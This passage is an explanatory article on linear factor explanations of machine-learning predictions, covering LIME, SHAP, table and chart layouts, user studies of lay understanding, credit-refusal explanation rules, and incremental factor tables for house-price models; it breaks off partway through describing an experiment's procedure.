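# Linear factor explanations of model predictions and how people read them in tables

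## What a linear factor explanation is

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples how to make predictions, such as the price of a house from its size and age. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways too complex for anyone to follow, even when the code is available. A linear factor explanation estimates the model's output by multiplying each of a few facts about the case by a weight and adding up the results, which a person could do by hand. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make models understandable to people, usually show the sum as a small table.

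An *attribute* is one column of the data about a case, such as living area or income. Its *factor* is the weight that multiplies its value, for instance $95,000 per thousand square feet. Factor times value gives the attribute's *contribution*, a signed amount in the units of the prediction. Many papers write "feature" for attribute and "feature attribution" for contribution. The *adjustment* is a constant that goes in at the end. Statisticians call it the intercept or bias term; the plainer name comes from Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, who built such tables for people with no training in machine learning. Altogether:

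estimate = (factor₁ × value₁) + (factor₂ × value₂) + … + adjustment

or, in symbols, ỹ = Σ wᵣxᵣ + w₀, where r runs over the attributes, w stands for the factors and x for the values.

### One house, row by row

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Attribute | Value | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 | $17,000 per bathroom | $34,000 |
| Living area | 1.5 thousand sq ft | $95,000 per thousand sq ft | $142,500 |
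| Adjustment | | | $150,000 |
| **Estimate from the table** | | | **$326,500** |
| **Model's output** | | | **$340,000** |

Two bathrooms at $17,000 each add $34,000, and 1,500 square feet at $95,000 per thousand add $142,500. With the adjustment, the total is $326,500. If the same factors hold for other houses, a reader can reuse them. For example, a third bathroom would raise the bathroom row to $51,000 and leave the other rows unchanged.

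Taken literally, the adjustment row is the price of a house with no bathrooms and no living area. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, think the row is likely to confuse lay readers, and they remove it by measuring every value from the average. Suppose the average house has 2.5 bathrooms and 2,000 square feet. The table's formula prices that house at $382,500. Our house has half a bathroom less (−$8,500) and 500 square feet less (−$47,500), which brings the total back to $326,500. The factors and the total are the same as before, but living area now contributes −$47,500 instead of +$142,500, because living area is now measured from the average instead of from zero. Every method that splits a prediction into a sum needs a reference point like this, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, and the contributions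 have no meaning without it.

The table's last two rows differ by $13,500 because two separate programs produced them. The *model* made the prediction, and the *explainer*, the simple linear formula behind the table, only approximates the model. *Faithfulness* is how closely the explainer's output matches the model's, so here the explainer is unfaithful by $13,500. *Accuracy* is how close a prediction is to the actual outcome. If the house sold for $300,000, the model would have missed by $40,000 and the explainer by $26,500. The explainer would be more accurate than the model, but its faithfulness would not change.

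Bo and colleagues tested a model and its explainer on 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington. The model was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, and its predictions differed from the sale price by about $132,500 on average. They fitted the explainer to the model's predictions, not to the sale prices. When it used a single set of factors for every house, its estimates differed from the model's predictions by $68,400.

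Some researchers use "faithfulness" more strictly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it, along with "correctness" and "fidelity", to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explainer can match the model's prediction and still fail this stricter standard, because many different sets of factors add up to $340,000.

### Where the factors come from

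When the model is itself linear, the table is the model, with no approximation error. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But linear models are often less accurate than more complex ones. When Bo and colleagues trained a linear formula directly on the sale prices, its average error was $145,100, compared with $132,500 for the forest. The difference was larger on a heart disease dataset, where a linear formula, with a curve that turned its sum into a probability, classified about 70% of patients correctly, compared with about 85% for the forest.

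A researcher can keep the complex model and still show factors by fitting a *global* explanation, which is a single set of factors for all cases. The method is ordinary linear regression, with the model's output for each case as the target instead of the true answer.

A *local* explanation has factors that hold only for one case and others like it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, tie the two kinds to different needs: global knowledge of a model suits someone looking for general patterns or for bias, and local knowledge suits someone who wants a particular decision justified, such as a refused loan. Local factors are usually more faithful, because a curve looks straighter over a short stretch. In the King County data they cut the average gap from $68,400 to $32,400. (Two sets of factors, one for houses under 2,500 square feet and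 one for the rest, came in between at $48,500.)

A local table describes the model only near the case it explains. Bo and colleagues show one for a 66-year-old house of 1,500 square feet, and its total is within 0.1% of the model's output. Its factor for living area is minus $18,000 per thousand square feet, but this doesn't show that the model generally predicts lower prices for larger houses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an attribute that matters across the whole model may not matter near a given case, and vice versa.

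### How LIME fits a local explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known way of producing local factors, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME never looks inside the model. It needs only to be able to run it, and it proceeds like this:

1. Generate many variants of the case by changing its attributes at random.
2. Run the model on every variant and record the output.
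3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it lies to the original case.
4. Find the linear formula whose estimates best match the recorded outputs, with close variants counting for more.

"Best" in the last step means the smallest weighted squared error, which is the total of weight × (model's output − formula's estimate)² over all the variants. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of attributes to keep the result readable. They first select a few attributes with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the formula's weights for those alone.

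For tables, the standard software also divides each numerical attribute into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail. It creates 5,000 variants by default. For each variant, it picks one of the four ranges at random for each attribute and draws a value from that range. In place of the drawn values, the linear formula uses a 1 for each attribute that falls in the same range as in the original case and a 0 for each that does not. The software also measures closeness by counting the attributes that fall in a different range, and it gives a variant less weight as that count rises. With the default setting given in the paper, a variant that differs on every attribute still carries about half the weight of one that differs on none.

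LIME's default output for our house would be a line such as "living area between 1,200 and 1,900 square feet: −$30,000". That number is already a contribution, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by anything. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, when the weights are nearly equal, it is four thirds of the difference between two averages: the model's average output over the variants in the same range as the case, minus its average output over all variants. LIME can also run without the ranges, and its coefficients are then true factors. The local tables of Bo and colleagues, which are based on LIME, multiply a factor by the raw value.

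Garreau and von Luxburg examined whether the procedure gives sensible answers for a model simple enough to check. They found that it does for a linear model. The coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and an attribute that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The main alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), comes from Lundberg and Lee. It takes the difference between a prediction and the model's average output over all cases, and divides it among the attributes. It does this with a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing winnings among players who cooperate. Each player's share is the amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins the game, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. In SHAP, the attributes are the players, and an attribute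 joins when its value becomes known.

To continue the house example with more invented numbers, suppose the model's average output is $382,500. The expected output is $372,500 if we know only that the house has two bathrooms, $347,500 if we know only its living area, and $340,000 if we know both. If we learn the number of bathrooms first, the expected output falls by $10,000, and learning the living area then lowers it by another $32,500. In the opposite order, it falls by $35,000 for living area and then $7,500 for bathrooms. Averaging over the two orders gives −$8,750 for bathrooms and −$33,750 for living area, which add up to −$42,500, the full difference between $382,500 and $340,000.

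For M attributes, the share of attribute j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of attributes that excludes j, including the empty group, and |S| is the size of the group. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the attributes in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when j is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the attributes in which exactly those in S come before j. With three attributes, that fraction is one third when S is empty, one third when S contains both of the other attributes, and one sixth when S contains just one of them.

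*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that recommend the rule. The shares add up to the distance from the average. Attributes that make the same difference to every group get the same share. An attribute that never makes a difference gets nothing. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, its shares are the sums of theirs. No other way of dividing has all four properties, and LIME does not guarantee them.

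The shares are hard to compute exactly because the number of groups doubles with each attribute and passes a billion at thirty. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut, evaluates only a sample of the groups and estimates the shares by weighted regression. It fills in the unknown attributes from other rows of the data as if the attributes were independent. Aas and colleagues warn that this can make the shares badly wrong when attributes are correlated.

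For a linear model whose attributes really are independent, the whole apparatus collapses into something familiar. Aas and colleagues give the proof, and it is short. When an attribute is unknown, its best stand-in is its average, so v(S) is the intercept, plus factor times value for each known attribute, plus factor times average for each unknown one. When j arrives, a single term changes, from factor times average to factor times value. The difference is

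φⱼ = factorⱼ × (valueⱼ − averageⱼ)

and it is the same whichever attributes came before. The fractions in the Shapley formula add up to one, so averaging over the orders leaves it as it is. For the linear formula in the table above, the SHAP values are therefore −$8,500 for bathrooms and −$47,500 for living area, exactly the contributions that Wang and colleagues' subtraction of averages produced. The starting point is the estimate for the average house, $382,500. (Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the bare intercept there, which in general adds up only if the attributes have already had their averages subtracted.)

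LIME and SHAP values for the same case can differ even when neither contains an error. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's probability of crashing. The SHAP values add up to the difference between that probability and the average for everyone with a licence, whereas the LIME values add up to the difference between that probability and an average over people similar to the driver.

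### When the output is a class

Many models sort cases into classes, such as "repays" and "defaults", by computing a probability. Contributions to a probability are awkward to add because the total can exceed 100%. The usual remedy is to add contributions to the *log-odds* instead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the class to the probability of its opposite. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher probabilities have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, is a factor table whose total is in log-odds. The model picks one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is below zero.

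The contributions in the table still add up, but a given contribution no longer changes the probability by a fixed amount. An attribute that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 95% only to 98%. Bo and colleagues, who chose house prices for their main study partly to avoid this problem, note that a factor's direction and rough size are still informative. Aas and colleagues see problems with both scales. Partial sums of contributions to a probability can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and contributions in log-odds are hard for people to interpret. They call the choice between the scales more practical than mathematical.

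Two tables that look alike may be on different scales, because papers differ in the quantity they explain. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, explains the probability. For models with several classes, Sarpong and Commey explain the raw score that the model computes before turning scores into probabilities. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses a global table from logistic regression to explain a neural network that classifies wines and mushrooms.

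When a model predicts a class, an explanation can also use a simplified form of contribution called an *importance score*. A signed contribution shows whether a factor counts for or against the predicted class. An importance score either omits the sign or replaces every contribution against the predicted class with zero. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a second study by the same team, compared signed contributions with scores of the second kind.

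### How researchers test understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests that have since become standard. In *forward simulation*, a person gets a case and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who reads the house table correctly will answer $326,500, which matches the explainer but is $13,500 off the model's output. A score on this test therefore depends on both the reader's skill and the explainer's faithfulness to the model. *Rules or Weights?* allows for this by defining success as agreement with either the model or the explainer.

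In *counterfactual simulation*, the person has to change the case so that the model's output changes. Suppose a model labels houses as above or below $350,000, and the task is to get our house labeled as above by changing its living area as little as possible. The table's estimate is $23,500 short. The reader divides that by $95,000 per thousand square feet and finds that the house needs about 250 more square feet. The attempt succeeds only if the model, and not just the explainer, gives the enlarged house the other label. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses the term differently. There, the experimenter changes the case and the participant predicts the model's output, which is closer to forward simulation on an altered input.

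*Perceived understanding* is how well people say they understand something, measured with rating scales. The 128 participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) rated their understanding of charts about a model at 3.61 out of 5 on average, and at 3.96 when a language model's explanation came with the chart. Such ratings can't establish whether people actually understood more. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) pairs its ratings with questions that have right answers. One question is whether the attribute that mattered most for one loan applicant matters most for all applicants, which identifies readers who mistake a local explanation for a global one.

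Baer and colleagues directly compared ratings with forward simulation. Their 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from highlighted stretches of a line graph, and the researchers controlled how much of each highlight fell in the right place. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group whose highlights were entirely correct. Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

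## How factors and contributions are laid out for lay readers

Bo and colleagues lay out their table as arithmetic, with a multiplication sign between value and factor and an equals sign before the contribution. They adapted it from an interface for linear models and had to extend it because their explainer and model can disagree. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from their local table for the 66-year-old house mentioned earlier. Grade is the county's rating of construction quality.

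| Attribute | Value | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1¾ | −2.2 | −3.8 |
| Living area (thousand sq ft) | 1.5 | −18 | −27 |
| Grade | 6 | −7.1 | −43 |
| Age (years) | 66 | 0.19 | 12 |
| Adjustment | | | 396 |
| Explainer's total | | | 336 |
| Model's output | | | 336 |
| Gap | | | 0.077% lower |

The explanation covers only the attributes in the attribute column, because only those can enter the sum. Wang and colleagues, who built on the same table, gave the attributes everyday names, such as "average blood sugar" for the laboratory measure HbA1c.

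Each value has a small green meter bar beside it. The bar's length shows roughly how high or low the value is, which helps readers who don't know whether 1,500 square feet is a lot. The bar is not used in the calculation.

The factor column holds the rates. In the local version, it is headed "Similar Case" to remind readers that the rates apply only to houses like this one. Another version has a second factor column for large houses. In that version, living area adds $95,000 per thousand square feet in an ordinary house. For a house of 2,500 square feet or more, the second column adds $120,000 to that rate, bringing it to $215,000.

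The contribution column, headed "Partial Price", saves readers the multiplication and puts every row in the same unit. Readers can't easily tell whether −$18,000 per thousand square feet matters more than $190 per year of age, but they can see that −$27,000 is a bigger amount than $12,000.

The original table shows the explainer's total and the model's output side by side at the right, with a "<" or ">" between them and the percentage gap underneath. For the invented house in the previous section, the gap would be 4.0%. Both teams show the gap during training so that participants learn early how closely the explainer follows the model. Wang and colleagues also use green for the explainer and blue for the model. Some of the 14 students Bo and colleagues interviewed may still have confused the two.

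People need some help to read this layout. Bo and colleagues gave their online participants a tutorial and then checked whether they could interpret and use the factors. Only 160 passed and 336 failed, so the study's results describe the roughly one-third who passed.

### Displays without factors

Explanations more often show contributions alone. A line such as "living area: −$47,500" gives the direction and size of an effect on one house, but no rate that readers could apply to another. Contributions also change from case to case even when the factors stay the same, which makes them hard to keep track of.

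An importance score gives even less information, because "living area: 47,500" doesn't show whether the size of the house raised or lowered the estimate.

A spreadsheet can show contributions as colors instead of numbers. *Making SHAP Rap* (Chromik, 2021) describes a table of loan applicants that shades each cell by the SHAP value of its attribute. Red means the attribute raised the predicted risk of default, and green means it lowered it. Readers can scan a row to see what drove one prediction, or sort a column to compare applicants who share a value. Short texts appear when the reader hovers over a cell, and orange icons mark contributions far outside the usual range. Box plots show how each value has contributed across many earlier cases.

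Sixteen people explored this display for 10 to 15 minutes and then used the box plots to predict the model's output for six applicants. Six of them did worse than random guessing. Another six rated their understanding at or above the middle of the scale and also had low errors. One participant found it "hard to read for a non-numbers person". There was no second display for comparison, and the quiz relied on the box plots, so the results provide little information about the shading itself.

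### Length, rounding, the adjustment and colour

Bo and colleagues cut the 22 attributes in the King County data to four to keep the table manageable. Wang and colleagues show five or six. Real applications can have about 100, and leaving most of them out shifts what they would have explained into the other factors, the adjustment, or the gap between the explainer and the model.

Bo and colleagues also round most figures to two significant digits, but give the adjustment three because it is added directly to the sum. The software calculates at full precision and shows the exact number when the reader hovers over a figure, but the printed arithmetic is slightly off. The five contributions in the table above add up to $334,200, not $336,000. Sixty-six years at $190 comes to $12,540, which would round to 13 thousand, not 12. The two final figures round to the same number, so they appear on screen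 as "336k < 336k".

Bo and colleagues give the adjustment its own row, and Wang and colleagues replace it with the estimate for an average case. LIME's standard chart leaves out the constant, so the visible contributions can't add up to the prediction. *Why model why?* (2020) tested LIME's output on people who had never worked with explainable AI. Every participant had trouble with the contributions because the numbers did not seem to add up, and only one in six could identify which figures determined the classification. Five asked for a legend, titles or a short explanation. The study was very small. Participants also complained of too much information in a poor layout, so the missing constant is probably only part of the problem.

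Colour has no standard meaning in these displays, so readers have to learn the code for each one. In Chromik's table, red marks what is unfavourable to the applicant. SHAP's own charts use red for any contribution that raises the output, so on a chart of house prices red marks the attributes that raise the predicted price. Wang and colleagues use red text in a table that shows how the factors for diabetes risk change when the model predicts heart disease. A red "(Opp)" there marks an attribute that now works in the opposite direction.

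### Raw and relative values

Whether values are measured from zero or from the average affects the printed numbers more than any other choice. In the previous section, this alone changed the living area's contribution from +$142,500 to −$47,500. The next table shows both versions of that house side by side and adds a second house with four bathrooms and an average living area.

| House | Row | Raw | Relative to average |
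|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bathrooms, 1,500 sq ft | Bathrooms | $34,000 | −$8,500 |
| | Living area | $142,500 | −$47,500 |
| | Constant | $150,000 | $382,500 |
| | Total | $326,500 | $326,500 |
| 4 bathrooms, 2,000 sq ft | Bathrooms | $68,000 | $25,500 |
| | Living area | $190,000 | $0 |
| | Constant | $150,000 | $382,500 |
| | Total | $408,000 | $408,000 |

The relative table's constant, its starting figure of $382,500, includes $190,000 for an average living area and $42,500 for an average number of bathrooms (2.5).

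For the second house, the two versions differ on which attribute matters most. Living area makes by far the largest contribution in the raw column, but in the relative column it contributes nothing and the bathrooms account for the whole difference from the average. Both are correct, because the raw column splits up the full price while the relative column splits up the difference from a typical house's price. The relative contributions also depend on which homes are averaged. Compared with flats that average 1,200 square feet, the first house's 1,500 square feet would contribute +$28,500.

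The factor is $95,000 per 1,000 square feet in every version, so a reader who sees it can work out that another 500 square feet adds $47,500. A reader who sees only contributions needs to know the reference point to interpret even their sign. Wang and colleagues didn't compare relative tables with raw ones in their experiments, so it is still a guess that lay readers do better with relative values.

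### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

SHAP values usually appear in charts. A bar chart has one bar per attribute, extending right or left from zero. A waterfall plot lays the same bars end to end, from the model's average output to the prediction, so readers can see how they add up. A force plot puts all the attributes on one line, with those that raise the output on one side and those that lower it on the other.

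Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether the two more elaborate charts help. They analysed answers from 267 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw two of the three charts, for two different houses in Boston, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about which attributes mattered most, four about whether an attribute raised or lowered the price, and three about the combined effect of several attributes. The percentages below are a typical participant's chances of answering correctly, calculated from the study's regression coefficients and averaged over the order in which people saw the charts.

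| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attributes | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of an effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effects | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The force plot was clearly worse for finding the most important attributes. Overall, the waterfall plot's small advantages over the bar chart could be due to chance, although people who saw a waterfall plot second did somewhat better with it on direction and combined effects. The force plot was no longer worse when people saw it second, perhaps because they had learned from the first chart what to look for.

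Response times were similar, except that people took longer to answer questions about importance with the force plot. Collaris and colleagues asked people how informative each chart was, not which one they preferred. The force plot got lower ratings than the bar chart, and the waterfall plot got about the same.

Some of SHAP's design choices looked awkward enough to explain these results, so the team repeated the study with 279 new participants, using a waterfall plot that ran from top to bottom and a force plot with the price-raising attributes on the right. Neither change produced a notable improvement. In the combined data, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. The authors tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

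Scores for direction were low partly because of one type of question, which asked what would happen to the predicted price if an attribute increased. The correct answer was that the chart doesn't show this, but 91% of participants answered that the price would rise or fall. A SHAP value is the credit an attribute gets for the current prediction, not the effect of changing that attribute. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime must mean cheaper houses. A factor column does give a rate of change, at least for the explainer, but the study had no factor table, so its finding about contribution charts leaves open whether a table would have done better.

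Charts can also mislead through their scale. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports a study in which SHAP's plots showed long bars even when every contribution was small. Some participants said that the changing scale had fooled them and that they needed extra time to find the real amounts.

### Wording the contributions

If a model predicts the risk that a borrower will default, a low income might appear as "+5%" even though it hurts the applicant's chances. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) tried two remedies. "Positive framing" always expresses contributions in terms of the outcome the reader wants, so the low income becomes −5% towards getting the loan. "Semantic labeling" states the direction in words, as in "this feature leads to +5% eligibility".

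Participants judged how understandable different versions of the explanations were for loan applications and music recommendations. Positive framing helped even when the prediction itself was negative. Once the rows had labels, the framing of the numbers no longer made a difference. So adding a few words to each row can largely replace a careful choice of sign.

Lay readers also seem to like longer texts. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), people rated a SHAP chart alone, the chart with a generic text, and the chart with a text written for the context. Laypeople rated each version higher than the one before. Doctors found every version easy to understand and asked for brevity. The evaluation used ratings and interviews, so it measured only perceived understanding.

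### Reasons for refusing credit

Many people see this kind of explanation only when a lender turns them down. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or to tell the applicant how to get them. A typical notice has entries such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In effect, it lists the attributes with the most damaging contributions and omits the values, factors and amounts. When a credit score played a part, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds the score and its key factors in order of importance, again with no amount for each.

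The choice of reference point matters here too, although applicants never see it. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender using a scoring system may give as reasons the attributes on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. An invented applicant scores 20 points for income and 15 for length of credit history. If people who just passed average 24 and 25, the main reason is length of credit history, at 10 points short. If all applicants average 35 and 22, the main reason is income, at 15 points short.

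The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists three areas of change: liability for unintended discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It does not list the duty to give reasons.

European law requires more. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of CK, an Austrian customer. A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although CK's credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and CK went to court to get it.

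On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a customer's data. The customer must be able to understand which data the company used and how. The court said it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, but that handing over an algorithm is not enough.

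Unlike a list of reasons, a factor table lets a reader work out how much a factor would have to change to produce a different result, as in the earlier example of the house that needed about 250 more square feet. But a table from an explainer describes an approximation of the model, which fits poorly with the words "actually applied" if the approximation differs greatly from the model.

The Court did not prescribe a format, and SHAP charts may be a risky choice. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, experts who assessed explanations found the SHAP plot confusing, and two thought it could mislead. Some still considered it partly suitable for customers who want to contest a decision, because it shows them where to ask further questions. One pointed out that a customer can contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

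## The view that people can learn a model from its factors

Brian Lim's research group at the National University of Singapore, which built the tables in *Incremental XAI* and *Transferable XAI*, makes the most developed case for showing people factors. The group argues that people can learn the model by studying a few good tables, much as a passenger learns taxi fares from a starting charge and a rate per mile. They should then be able to estimate the model's output for cases without an explanation.

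Bo and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Tim Miller's distinction between two purposes of an explanation. One is to identify a few causes of a single outcome. The other, which they adopt, is to form a general idea of how something behaves in order to predict and control it later. They note that many studies have found no measurable gain in understanding from explanations, and they argue that people have to remember an explanation before they can apply it.

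### Why a factor carries over to the next house

In the group's single table for all King County houses, each bathroom adds $17,000, so a house with 1¾ bathrooms gets about $30,000 from that row. Bo and colleagues object to contributions because a reader who remembers only the $30,000 contribution has learned about that one house, while a reader who remembers the $17,000 factor can reuse it for the next.

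*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), a mathematical treatment of how to credit a model's output to its attributes, makes the same distinction. For a linear model, it gives the coefficients as a natural global attribution and the coefficients times the attribute values as a natural local one.

A reader can often work out the factors from the contributions. If two bathrooms contribute $34,000, measured from zero, each must be worth $17,000. If the contributions are measured from the average, the reader can work out the rate for living area from two houses with different living areas. But this takes effort and a known reference point, and some rows don't contain enough information. The four-bathroom house in the previous section had exactly the average living area, so its relative contribution was $0. Someone who saw only that row might conclude that living area doesn't matter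 to the estimate, even though the factor is $95,000 per thousand square feet. And if the model is not linear, its SHAP values may not come from any fixed rate, so a rate calculated from one house may be wrong for the next.

People who see only contributions still generalize from them. *Explanation Navigator* describes a reader who correctly sees which attributes counted most for one applicant, but wrongly infers that raising an attribute with a negative contribution would improve the outcome. The sign of the factor would show whether to raise or lower the attribute, at least for the explainer.

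A factor is useful in a new case only if it also holds there, and local factors often don't. For example, in the local table for the 66-year-old house, a better construction grade lowers the price. The reader also has to remember the factor. *Rules or Weights?*, by Bin Rawshan and colleagues from the same group, includes this requirement in a computer simulation of a reader, which stores each factor as a separate item in memory.

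### Short tables and faithful tables

The two requirements are in tension. In *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from NUS Computing at Lim's university, Lim says that developers often cut factors to make an explanation easier, which oversimplifies the model.

The group had already tried one solution in *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared short linear explanations, which use one factor for each attribute, with generalized additive models, which draw a curve for each attribute. The linear explanations were the easiest to take in but the least accurate, while the curves were the most accurate but the hardest to take in. COGAM uses plain factors for some attributes and smoothed curves for others, and falls between the two in both accuracy and ease of reading.

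Bo and colleagues object that a compromise like this improves one explanation at a time, whereas people can add to what they know. They draw on the way physics is taught. Students first learn Newton's mechanics, which works at everyday speeds, and later learn relativity as a correction for very high speeds.

The tables differ in how much a reader has to remember. With four attributes and an adjustment, a single table for all houses has five numbers. Two tables, one for small houses and one for large, have ten. Local tables have five numbers for each house, so a reader who has studied twenty houses has seen a hundred numbers, and those for one house needn't resemble those for another. Bo and colleagues wanted an explanation nearly as short as the single table and nearly as faithful as the two tables.

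### Base factors and increments

Their method first splits the houses into two groups. The software tries every attribute and every threshold, such as a grade of 8 or an age of 40 years. For each candidate split, it fits a separate linear formula to each group and adds up the errors of the two formulas. It then keeps the split with the smallest total error. Statisticians call the result a *linear model tree*, a decision tree that ends in formulas instead of single values. For the King County houses, the best split was at 2,500 square feet of living area. The researchers also moved this threshold by hand from the 10th to the 90th percentile of living area, and the total error was lowest at the value the software had chosen.

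The split uses only one attribute so that people can read it. Other methods could draw a slanted boundary, such as "16 × bathrooms + 120 × grade is less than 697", but few readers could tell at a glance which side a house falls on.

The larger group supplies the *typical* cases, here the smaller houses, and gets a set of *base factors*. The other group holds the *outliers*. Their factors are the base factors plus *increments*:

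factor for a large house = base factor + increment

The software fits both sets at once by minimizing

L = Σₖ (ỹₖ − ŷₖ)² + λ Σᵣ |Δwᵣ|

The first sum measures unfaithfulness by comparing the explainer's estimate ỹₖ with the model's output ŷₖ for each house k in the training data. The second sum adds up the absolute values of the increments Δwᵣ. The constant λ sets the penalty per unit of increment.

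This second part is an L1 penalty, which Lasso also uses to drop attributes in LIME. An increment stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the squared error faster than λ per unit. A penalty on the squares of the increments would be almost zero for small increments, so it would leave many of them for the reader to learn.

The next table lists the resulting factors and shows them applied to two houses from the study's tutorial and screening test. The first is the 66-year-old house again. Some products look slightly inexact because of rounding.

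| Row | Base factor | Increment from 2,500 sq ft | Small house | Large house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | $25,000 each | none | 1¾: $45,000 | 2½: $64,000 |
| Living area | $95,000 per 1,000 sq ft | $120,000 | 1,500 sq ft: $140,000 | 2,800 sq ft: $600,000 |
| Grade | $140,000 per grade | none | 6: $820,000 | 9: $1,200,000 |
| Age | $3,100 per year | $760 | 66 years: $210,000 | 16 years: $62,000 |
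| Adjustment | −$917,000 | −$371,000 | −$917,000 | −$1,290,000 |
| Explainer's total | | | $296,000 | $667,000 |
| Model's output | | | $336,000 | $645,000 |

The increment for living area applies to the large house's whole area, not just the part above 2,500 square feet, and the lower adjustment partly offsets it.

Bo and colleagues compared this with two independent tables, which they call "subglobal" explanations. Without the penalty on large increments, a bathroom is worth $16,000 in a small house and $57,000 in a large one, and a thousand square feet of living area is worth $63,000 and $240,000 respectively. With the penalty, a bathroom is worth $25,000 in both. The base factors also differ from those in the single table for all houses, where a bathroom adds $17,000, because they describe only the smaller houses and the penalty has shifted them.

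The saving is small in this example, since the two independent tables contain ten numbers and the base factors with their three increments contain eight. Readers may benefit more from learning the factors for large houses as changes to factors they already know.

### What the shorter table costs in faithfulness

The average gap between each kind of explainer and the model, in thousands of dollars, was as follows.

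| Houses | Single table | Base and increments | Two separate tables | Local tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.4 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 32.4 |
| Under 2,500 sq ft | 54.3 | 41.3 | 35.1 | 26.9 |
| 2,500 sq ft and over | 107.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 47.0 |

The increments provide most of the benefit of a second table. The penalty adds $5,300 to the average gap, with a larger increase for small houses than for large ones, because a base factor shared by both groups fits the small houses less well. The explainer with increments still misses the model's output for a large house by $87,700 on average, which is a large error if the goal is to know the model.

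On two other datasets, the penalty did less harm. For a heart disease model, the average gap was 18.2 percentage points of predicted risk with a single table, 15.7 with increments, 15.5 with separate tables and 8.9 with local ones. The best split for this model was at age 58. For a model of cars' fuel economy, the gaps were 1.91, 1.11, 1.08 and 0.53 miles per gallon, in the same order. The software split this model by horsepower.

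Bo and colleagues also tried the formulas as replacements for the model, training them on the actual sale prices. The formulas with increments had an average error of $139,800, which was lower than that of a single linear formula but higher than that of the random forest. The group therefore kept the forest and used the formulas to explain it.

### What people learned from the house tables

Bo and colleagues first watched 14 students think aloud while using the tables. Most students liked factors that changed with the kind of house, and one found it unrealistic for a bathroom always to be worth the same amount. One student found the increments easier to remember than a second table because there were fewer numbers, while another found the extra addition slow. A third thought the increments gave more accurate estimates than separate tables would, but separate tables are more accurate.

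Two students' comments conflict. One thought the increase for large houses made sense because their land costs more. The other, looking at the single table, expected living area to count for less in a large house because extra space matters less to someone who already has plenty. People can find a reason for a factor in either direction, so their feeling that the numbers make sense is weak evidence that they have learned them.

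The main experiment used 160 online participants who had passed the screening questions, about a third of those who tried. Each participant worked with one kind of table: single, increments, separate or local. The interface came from earlier experiments on New York apartment prices, but Bo and colleagues didn't reuse that data because a plain linear formula predicted the prices so well that an explainer had little to simplify.

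Every participant went through 30 houses, drawn from a pool that was half small and half large. For each house there were three pages:

1. The participant saw the attributes and values, with the factors hidden, and estimated both the explainer's total and the model's output.
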